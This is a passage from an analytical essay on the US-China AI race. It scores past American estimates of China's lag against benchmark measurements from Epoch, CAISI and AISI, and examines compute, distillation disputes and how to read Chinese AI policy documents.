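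Chinese opinion is harder to compare. In a survey of students in China published by the Jamestown Foundation, 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and only 7.5% thought the harm could be greater. Some 31% wanted the government to regulate AI and 6% did not. Students are not typical of the country, and the questions were about AI in general, not the United States. But if their optimism is widespread, many Chinese people would see less danger in a fast race than Americans do, and so less benefit in mutual restraint.

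### From the public to officials

Members of the public do not decide on chip controls or read secret intelligence, so polling them on who leads in AI cannot show what either government believes. Findings from psychological experiments on the public apply better to officials. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, combined 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary people given the same treatment. The two groups differed less than political scientists usually assume, and many of the differences in their attitudes came from the makeup of each group rather than the elites' expertise.

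Officials also work in committees, which may not correct individual mistakes. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments in which groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour confrontation. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues, 2025), groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed it less when new information arrived. If real committees behave the same way, a costly signal from Beijing may have to be larger than Kydd's rational states would need.

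Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500 for *Under Pressure*, and found a noticeable range of views on China. Many still described groupthink or what they called "hawkflation", and about a quarter of those surveyed reported professional pressure. Officials' public statements may therefore be more hawkish than their own views, just as Chinese respondents may give more patriotic answers than they believe.

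## American estimates of Chinese AI against the measurements

Since about 2023, several organisations have run the same tests on American and Chinese models, so researchers can now score American claims about Chinese AI much as Wohlstetter scored forecasts of Soviet missiles. Older claims are harder to score because few earlier tests covered both countries' models, and people who talked about "AI" often meant face recognition or mobile payments.

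### The alarms of 2018 to 2021

Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born investor who used to run Google's business in China, made the most detailed forecast in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). He believed that researchers had already made the main discoveries in AI and that success now depended on applying them. He thought this favoured China, which had abundant data, aggressive entrepreneurs and a supportive government.

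Lee divided AI into four areas and estimated how capability in each was split between the two countries. He rated internet services, such as recommendations, 50–50 and expected China to lead 60–40 within five years. In face and speech recognition, he expected China's lead to grow from 60–40 to 80–20. He expected the American lead in business software to shrink from 90–10 to 70–30. In self-driving vehicles and drones, where China trailed 90–10, he expected it to draw level.

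Nobody has measured the two countries on Lee's scale. TikTok's recommendations and China's surveillance-camera industry suggest that his first two forecasts were at least reasonable. But his premise failed, because the next five years brought large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. These fitted none of his four areas, and American companies built the best ones.

In *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (2020), Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in commercial and military AI, citing its internet users, payment data, graduates and research papers. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official body that Schmidt chaired, warned that China could overtake the United States within a decade if current trends did not change.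 That October Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the *Financial Times* that the contest was "already over". He then said he had meant that the United States would have no chance in 15 years unless it woke up, but he stood by his claim that China was already leading.

The commission's warning is nearly impossible to refute, because the decade it covers runs to 2031 and Washington itself changed the trends by restricting chip sales in 2022. Chaillan's claim about the present was much bolder, and it is hard to reconcile with the American lead in every later measurement of general models.

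Model size also misled people. In June 2021 a Beijing research institute announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. The model had little lasting influence. Parameter counts were a poor guide to what a model could do, as factory counts had been to how many missiles the Soviets would deploy.

### The belief that China was years behind

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 changed American views of Chinese AI. When the Chinese search company Baidu presented its rival, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, it showed recorded demonstrations and its shares fell. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023), by Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, put Chinese language models at least two or three years behind American ones. In May 2024, Schmidt said that the United States was two or three years ahead. Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, had said a month earlier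 that China was possibly two years behind, so the belief was not just American complacency.

These estimates were too pessimistic about China. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures how long Chinese models take to match American scores. In its data, which run to December 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

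Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, when no other company had matched it, so their guess was wrong but not unreasonable. Schmidt had more evidence against his guess. By that November, he was telling a Harvard audience that China had caught up remarkably over the previous six months.

### The DeepSeek shock

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had previewed its first such model only four months earlier. Soon afterwards Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips for training AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, published by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, recounts that the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment" and that "everyone" began saying China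 had caught up.

Much of the alarm was about how little DeepSeek had apparently spent to train R1, just $6 million. But that figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model it later turned into R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

This was the cost of V3's final training run, and DeepSeek openly stated in the report that it excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the purchase of the 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $61 million at an assumed $30,000 each. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips in total. The figure also excluded the extra training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek reported in a *Nature* paper in September 2025 had cost a further $294,000,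 again using rental prices.

Comparing $6 million with an American company's whole budget was therefore a mistake. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a fairer comparison in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He wrote that one of Anthropic's leading models cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. He thought DeepSeek's savings were roughly what the industry's falling costs would predict. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter chip controls, but his estimate of the lag fits Epoch's average.

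R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o3-mini, released 11 days later, scored 141.0, and the margins of error overlap. People who said that China had caught up were close to right when R1 came out, but they were wrong to expect it to last. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese model in Epoch's data scored 145.3, below the 146.8 of o3, which OpenAI had released in April. By then, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154.0.

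A more recent claim also overrates China. *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, put the American lead at only two to three months. The piece argued against a race, so hawks are not the only people who exaggerate Chinese AI.

| Claim | Date | Later measurement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee: China will lead in internet services and recognition, and draw level in autonomous AI | 2018 | No test on his scale; American companies led in language models, which he did not foresee | Mixed |
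| Allison and Schmidt: China is a full peer | 2020 | Every frontier model since 2023 was American | Probably too high for general models |
| National Security Commission: China could lead within a decade | 2021 | China still behind in 2026 | Open until 2031 |
| Chaillan: China already leads | 2021 | Every frontier model since 2023 was American | Too high |
| Toner, Xiao and Ding: at least two or three years behind | 2023 | Never more than 14 months behind | Too low |
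| Schmidt: two or three years behind | May 2024 | Never more than 14 months behind | Too low |
| Amodei: seven to ten months behind | January 2025 | Seven months on average | About right |
| Many commentators: China has caught up | January 2025 | Very close that month, at least eight months behind by December | Too high |
| The Cipher Brief: two to three months behind | 2026 | About four to eight months behind | Too high |

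### How far behind in 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, runs the most careful public tests. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method, borrowed from school examinations, treats each model as a student and each task as a question. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then looks for the American model with about the same ability, which for V4 Pro was GPT-5, released in August 2025.

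CAISI reports the results on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 looked only about two months behind the leading American models. CAISI repeated one of those tests and got the same result, so DeepSeek had apparently not invented its scores. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. But on PortBench, a private set of programming tasks that no developer could have trained on, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

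Benchmark tuning (training a model to do well on particular tests) could produce this pattern, as could accidentally including test questions in the training data. But the private tests also involve different and harder work, so V4 might just be worse at long programming jobs.

The next leading Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did better. The Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released it on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it level with GPT-5.2, from the previous December, which implies a lag of six months. On cyber tasks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, a lag of four months. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8. Small choices of method also affect the results. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and without it scores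 were 5 to 10% lower.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model and found that it matched Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks but only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on simulated attacks with many steps. In July, AISI therefore estimated a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. By November Z.ai had a successor, GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* rates it the best open-weight model at cyber tasks and puts it six or seven months behind the best closed models.

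Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of a four-month lag, up from three months in its earlier estimate, is often confused with the lag between China and the United States. Both estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. The distinction matters less than it might seem, because the highest-scoring open-weight models in the May data were Chinese. The four-month figure is also an average from January 2026, while the seven-month figure is an average for 2023 to 2025.

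The same data could support a longer lag. Epoch put the average gap at eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag is shorter if it is measured by when any American company first reached a given score, because Google and others were ahead of OpenAI for part of that time.

The measured gap also depends on the date of the comparison. On 25 July 2025 Alibaba released a model that scored 2.2 points below the best American one in Epoch AI's data. GPT-5 came out 13 days later and the gap grew to 4.7 points, though Chinese AI had not become any worse.

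### What a 3% gap means

Some widely quoted figures make the United States and China look almost equal in AI. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) took its headline from the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which put the gap between the top models at 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the news company, found a gap of 3% in October, down from 9% in May and about 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* covered an intermediate reading from the summer.

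A percentage gap between models' ratings can mean very little, because the zero point of the ratings is arbitrary. The 2025 edition of the Stanford index calculated its gap from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. If the 2026 edition did the same and the top American rating was about 1,500, a gap of 2.7% would be about 40 points, and users would prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing the models or the votes.

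Epoch's index has a similar problem. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores only 16% lower than GPT-5, from August 2025, even though GPT-5 is much more capable.

Bloomberg's figure has a firmer basis because it uses LiveBench, which scores answers out of 100. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Even so, DeepSeek's model lost 14% more points than Anthropic's (18.9 against 16.6), and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. When the best models already do well on most of a test, it has little room to show a gap between them.

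Harder tests produced a very different result within two months. In late November, the leading American model scored 65 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis and the leading Chinese model scored 47, a gap of 28%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. New American releases explain part of the change, but Artificial Analysis had also recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse. The article suggested that the lag could reach nine months, but it applied Barry's finding about cyber tasks to AI in general.

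The table collects the main readings for 2026.

| Yardstick | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index, top models | April | 2.7% |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, five areas | May | 8 months |
| Epoch, open-weight against closed models | May | 4 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, overall | July | 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, cyber | July | 4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2, cyber | July | 4–7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, LiveBench | October | 3% |
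| Barry, GLM-5.3, cyber | November | 6–7 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | November | 28% |

Lags in months are the better guide. They have their own faults, but they compare Chinese models with something familiar, and tests by two governments and an independent institute roughly agree. The tests suggest that Chinese models were about half a year behind for most of 2026. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has given a similar estimate of six to nine months.

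### Chips, compute and money

The American lead in resources is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute (the chips and processing capacity used to train and run models) installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. It forecasts that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

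These estimates are incomplete. Epoch estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought compute equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced chips into China. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's AI compute. Caixin Global puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, but comparing the two countries on private investment leaves out Chinese state funding.

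Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company wants to sell more chips in China, has said that China is "right behind us". Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Chinese chips have improved on several measures, but that China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia chips and that limits on chipmaking equipment make large-scale production costly.

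China's resources have misled forecasters in both directions. Around 2020, its abundant data led people to overrate its AI, and in 2023 and 2024 its shortage of chips encouraged the belief that it would stay years behind the United States.

### Models nobody outside can test

Public tests also miss unreleased models. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Tang Jie, chief scientist at Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, has warned that the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies have many such models. His warning is some evidence against the idea that China is hiding a lead.

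*If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, starts with a Chinese lag of six to seven months and adds two months to account for unreleased models. It argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The two months are the author's personal estimate, which would be too high if a Chinese company had a strong unreleased model.

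Even after a Chinese model is released, a headline could put it ahead of or behind American models, depending on which one it is compared with. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) counted that Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, but beat Claude Fable 5, a stronger Anthropic model, on only 12.

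### The distillation dispute

American companies say Chinese developers have distilled American models, meaning they trained their own models on the American models' outputs, on a huge scale and without permission. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fake accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. ChinaTalk reports that MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of them and concentrated on programming. In September Anthropic accused Alibaba of a campaign of 151 million exchanges and said Xiaomi had harvested customers' coding sessions.

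Several leading Chinese developers deny that they owe their progress to distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's R1 paper, the company said it had trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not deliberately added other models' outputs. It conceded that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 could have learned from them indirectly.

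Outsiders cannot settle the dispute. Anthropic can count requests to its own models, but it cannot tell from its logs what the senders did with the answers. DeepSeek's reply covers only one model, not later ones or those of other companies. Distillation in itself is also normal practice, and DeepSeek used it openly to make smaller versions of R1.

DeepSeek's work with those smaller models shows how much training on another model's answers can achieve. When DeepSeek trained a mid-sized Alibaba model by trial and error alone, the model scored 47% on a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek trained the same model on answers from R1, it scored 72.6%.

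The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, used such results to estimate how much distillation reduces China's lag. As ChinaTalk explains, the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, or just over three months for each doubling of compute. The think tank estimates that distillation cuts this lead by 6.5 months, which leaves a lag close to the one Epoch measured.

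This neat agreement rests on thin evidence. A developer can copy its own model in the laboratory more easily than it can copy a rival's through fake accounts. Companies also spend much of their compute on serving customers, so the American advantage in training compute may be less than 16 to 1, in which case China would need less help to reach its present position. Efficient methods could also explain some of China's progress, though ChinaTalk's author doubts that companies with little compute find more of them than companies with a lot.

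Distillation does not make a Chinese model less capable, so it is no reason to lower an estimate of what China can do today. It does matter for forecasts, because a developer that relies on copying will struggle to overtake the company it copies. Someone who assumes that China will keep progressing at its recent rate may therefore wrongly expect it to take the lead.

Anthropic's new defences against distillation may provide a better test of how much it matters. The company says early evidence suggests they have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If that holds and distillation really is worth half a year, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen noticeably. If Chinese models keep pace, the American companies have probably exaggerated distillation's importance. The result may be hard to interpret because Washington has also tightened the rules on renting chips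 to Chinese companies abroad, which could widen the gap too. The defences may also work less well for programming, since distillers can still see the code that a model writes and the steps it takes.

### Inflation or swings

Prominent Americans overrated Chinese AI around 2020, underrated it in 2023 and early 2024, and overrated it again in January 2025. These errors went in both directions, so American opinion did not steadily overstate Chinese AI capabilities. Schmidt made the first two errors himself and had begun to change his mind again before R1 appeared.

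Each swing in American estimates followed a highly visible event, such as the release of ChatGPT or R1, or a new leaderboard record. The lag itself changed much less. Between May and the following January, the claimed lag fell from two or three years to zero, a bigger change than the whole range in Epoch's data since 2023.

The list of claims is short, though, and they were chosen because they were famous. Journalists are more likely to quote someone who says the race is over than someone who estimates a gap of seven months. Some of the swings may also come from different people speaking up at different times, with sceptics of Chinese AI getting more attention after ChatGPT and alarmists after R1. Scoring every estimate that witnesses have given to Congress would be a fairer test.

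Even so, the swings do not cancel out, because in the contest model a false report of parity speeds up a race the most. The errors of January 2025 were false reports of parity, and reading the 3% figure as near equality makes the same mistake.

The public seems to have paid little attention to the tests. In Pew's June poll, far more Americans named China than the United States as the leader in AI. Z.ai had just released GLM-5.2, and even that model was six months behind by CAISI's measure.

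## American readings of what China wants from AI

American analysts who agree that Chinese models are about half a year behind can still disagree about what Beijing wants from AI. Some may think China is trying to build AGI before the United States does, while others may think it mainly wants AI in its factories, hospitals and government offices. Either group might add that the Chinese armed forces want AI too. The word "race" also covers several contests. Kreps and colleagues let each contributor to their collection define it, and point out that Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre have counted five separate AI races between the two countries.

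China's aims matter because they affect what it stands to gain or lose from racing. Both camps cite the same few Chinese documents, and some of their disagreement comes from the English translations.

### The 2017 plan

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan's goal for 2030, as translated in DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), is to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center", with theories, technologies and applications at "world-leading levels". The State Council also described AI as "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to occupy the "commanding heights" of the technology.

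This English wording is slightly stronger than the Chinese requires. The word translated as "primary", *zhuyao*, can also mean "major", and Chinese has no articles, so "a major AI innovation centre" is a possible reading. The summary in China Justice Observer's *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the goal as Chinese AI "generally" leading the world by 2030, but DigiChina's version omits "generally". Neither point changes the ambition much. To lead the world, China would have to overtake the United States, although the goal mentions neither a rival nor what China would do with its lead.

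Most of the plan is about the economy and public services. The State Council wanted the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, and it listed uses from crop-growing to elder care. Cooperation between civilian and military researchers is one of six main tasks and gets a single paragraph, in which the State Council calls for AI to support "command and decision-making, military deduction [war-gaming], defense equipment". The paragraph's length is weak evidence of China's priorities, because governments rarely publish their war plans in an industrial strategy.

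AGI is not among the plan's strategic objectives. The research agenda does include systems whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", but this is one item in a long list of research topics and concerns systems that combine people and machines. Quoted alone, the phrase sounds like a superintelligence programme.

### "AI Plus"

The more recent policy is much more clearly about using AI. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), usually called "AI Plus", sets a target of over 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and over 90% by 2030. The policy does not specify whether these are percentages of people, companies or devices.

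Journalists have made the target sound larger. *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (The Star, 2026) described it as integrating AI into 90% of China's economy. The official list of smart devices includes AI-powered phones, so selling new phones could bring China much closer to its actual target than to the one The Star described.

"AI Plus" mentions neither AGI nor the armed forces, which supports the view that Beijing's priority is spreading AI through the economy. But the State Council addressed the document to provinces and civilian ministries, so the lack of any mention of the military is weak evidence. The document also asks officials to get better at using AI for "maintaining and shaping national security", and calls for breakthroughs in very large computing clusters, which developers could use to train frontier models.

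### One phrase in the Five-Year Plan

In March 2026 China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities to 2030. In the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, as translated by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, the government promises to encourage several kinds of AI "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

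Whether China's 15th Five-Year Plan mentions AGI depends on how one translates *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The state news agency Xinhua uses "artificial general intelligence" in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), as does Paul Triolo in DigiChina's expert forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). In the same forum, Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, prefers "general-purpose AI". She argues that the Chinese term refers to how many things a system can be used for, whereas American definitions of AGI usually emphasise humanlike intelligence.

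Both translations are defensible. Chinese researchers normally use the term for AGI, but officials have also used it for today's large language models. In May 2023, the city of Beijing issued measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng* that dealt largely with such models. A month earlier, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, had told officials to take its development seriously. China's leaders were therefore interested in it well before the Five-Year Plan, though it is unclear exactly what they meant by the term.

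The word "explore" may be more informative than the mention of AGI, because a promise to explore pathways is a much weaker commitment than a promise to build something by a certain date. Costigan also notes that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, did not mention AGI, and she infers that Beijing sees it as a longer-term goal.

Readers disagree about the plan's tone as well. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds it "remarkably subdued" on AI, while MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) emphasises a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to make China a technological leader. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. He found military metaphors in the Chinese plan but also quoted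 the American AI Action Plan, which aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Anyone who treats martial language as proof that China wants to dominate would have to conclude the same about the United States.

The plan's military chapters are better evidence of what China wants than metaphors are. The government promises in them to "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and to make it easier for the armed forces to adopt advanced civilian technology. The defence publisher Janes concludes that the plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, the Chinese term for war fought with AI and autonomous systems. The plan therefore contains a detailed six-part programme for spreading AI, a firm commitment to military AI and half a sentence about AGI.

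### Companies that do want AGI

Some leading Chinese developers are trying to build AGI, and are much more explicit about it than their government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he wants to create AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's first goal, and that September he described it as a step towards superintelligence. By then Alibaba had promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years.

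It is less clear that these companies speak for Beijing. Their executives, like American ones, have commercial reasons to talk about AGI, because doing so attracts investors and ambitious researchers. The companies' businesses also differ. According to an article in The Cipher Brief, Zhipu earns over 60% of its revenue by installing AI for other businesses, while MiniMax earns about 70% by selling access to its models abroad. The article says that Washington often mistakes this competitive industry for a single state-directed effort. Jervis described the same error of seeing others as more unified than they are.

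Charles Sun of Yale, writing in the DigiChina forum, describes China's AI industry as something between a free market and a centrally directed one. He says the state uses subsidies and purchases to encourage companies to do what it wants, rather than ordering them to build particular models. Zhipu, for example, adapted its models to Chinese chips because this helps it win public contracts. If Beijing did decide to race for AGI, it could use the same methods to enlist companies that already have the necessary researchers and ambition.

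### How American officials read China

The boldest American proposal came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It also recommended letting the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and giving the project's supplies the highest defence priority.

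The recommendation does not name a Chinese AGI programme. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission's judgement that the two countries are "neck and neck", with the leader depending on the technology. That judgement compares capability across many technologies and does not show what Beijing is trying to build. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. This would be a reason for the United States to want AGI even if China did not. The Manhattan Project is also an unfortunate comparison, because a mistaken fear of a German bomb helped to start it.

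*Two Loops* (2026), by researchers at the USCC, describes a different danger. It argues that Chinese factories produce valuable data as they adopt AI, and that developers can use this data to build better industrial AI. Open models make this cheaper because companies need less computing power to use them. Chip controls might therefore slow the training of frontier models without preventing China from gaining an advantage in manufacturing. If this is right, a China that cared only about spreading AI would still be a serious economic rival, though the case for an American AGI programme would be weaker.

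In *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party called DeepSeek a profound threat to American security. It said that DeepSeek's app sent Americans' data to China, that its answers followed Communist Party censorship and that the company had probably copied American models. It also suspected DeepSeek of using chips that export controls were meant to keep out of China. The evidence for censorship is strong, because anyone can test it by asking the model about Tiananmen Square. The findings are mostly about espionage, propaganda and theft, and a company could do everything the committee alleged without any government plan to reach AGI.

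The intelligence agencies wrote in their *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2025 that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. The date matches the 2017 plan, but "displace" is the agencies' own word for a goal that Chinese officials describe as leading the world. The word fairly describes what would happen to the rankings if China succeeded. Readers would overestimate China's hostility if they took it to mean that China's purpose was to harm the United States, which the 2017 plan alone cannot show.

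The Pentagon has firmer evidence about military aims. Its 2023 report on the Chinese armed forces described a concept called "multi-domain precision warfare", in which commanders would use big data and AI to find weak points in American forces and strike them. In December 2025 it reported that China expected to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. American officials can worry about how China would use AI in such a war without believing that China is racing to build AGI. But planning for a war doesn't show that a country wants one, a distinction that Team B tended to miss.

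### The case that China is mainly spreading AI

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment put more weight on China's domestic goals. Chan was a guest on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), which starts from the premise that the two countries have different AI strategies. *Full Stack* (2025), a RAND paper he co-wrote, describes Chinese government support for every layer of AI, from chips to applications. A country that only wanted to be first to AGI would have less reason to spread its support so widely.

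*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), by Sheehan and Scott Singer, describes how the Chinese government has alternated between promoting AI and controlling it. Officials tended to tighten the rules when they felt confident about the economy and Chinese technology, and to relax them when they felt behind. This pattern fits poorly with the idea that China has been in a steady sprint since 2017. It also suggests that officials worry about losing control of information and companies at home, as well as about losing to America.

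Xi Jinping has made similar priorities public. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he called for AI development that emphasised applications. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds the same emphasis in the Five-Year Plan, which it says treats AI as a general-purpose technology rather than focusing exclusively on the frontier. The paper still urges American and European officials to treat the plan as a warning, because widespread use of AI could make China richer and more influential.

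Those who are more worried reply that these goals can coexist. A government can put AI into hospitals, buy it for the army and support a few companies that want AGI, as the United States does. Wider use of AI also brings in revenue that companies can spend on research. The Cipher Brief, though critical of the race, suggests that military advantage may go to whoever deploys AI fastest rather than whoever trains the best model. If so, China's skill at deploying AI could help its armed forces more than a slightly better model would.

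A Chinese AGI effort might also look different from an American one. William Hannas and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025) that many Chinese scientists doubt large language models alone can lead to AGI and favour other approaches, including some that imitate the brain. The "AI Plus" policy also supports research along several technical paths. Americans who look only for giant language models could therefore miss a Chinese AGI programme. But research on many approaches is normal in science, and a theory that counts both heavy and light spending on language models as signs of a race could not be disproved.

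### Evidence that could separate the readings

When China's goals for AI compete for the same chips, money or people, the government's choices are better evidence of its priorities than its official documents. The documents will not settle the argument over what China wants from AI, because a government with several goals can describe all of them truthfully.

| Choice | More likely in a race for AGI | More likely if the priority is spreading AI |
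|---|---|---|
| Use of compute | A few huge clusters reserved for the best developers | Many data centres that ordinary businesses can rent cheaply |
| Secrecy | Developers keep their best models and methods to themselves | Developers release models and publish methods |
| Military contracts | The armed forces pay for new frontier models | The armed forces mostly buy tools based on existing models |
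| Foreign chips | Companies buy as many of the best chips as they can get | The state favours weaker domestic chips to build up its own industry |

The Chinese government's visible effort on compute is mostly going into sharing it. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum that local officials had rushed to build data centres without checking whether anyone needed them. The Five-Year Plan is meant to control this building, connect scattered facilities into a national network and move more businesses onto shared cloud services. The government also promises only feasibility studies for very large clusters. A decision to build one and reserve it for DeepSeek or Alibaba would be strong evidence of a race, but the lack of one is weaker evidence of restraint, because a country short of chips has to use them carefully whatever its goals.

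The evidence on secrecy is mixed. DeepSeek has released its main models and published its methods, and the "AI Plus" policy encourages open-source work, but Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. This shows that Beijing considers their knowledge valuable, but many governments would protect an important industry in the same way.

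Military contracts show that Chinese AI has military as well as civilian uses. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) examined almost 3,000 AI-related contracts that the Chinese armed forces awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were the leading suppliers, but many private companies and universities also won contracts. Reuters found a dozen military tenders in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek. These tenders do not prove that DeepSeek cooperated, because its models are open-weight and the military can use them without its help. They also provide little evidence about whether the Chinese government plans to build AGI. The Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, and few Americans would call this proof that their own government plans to build AGI.

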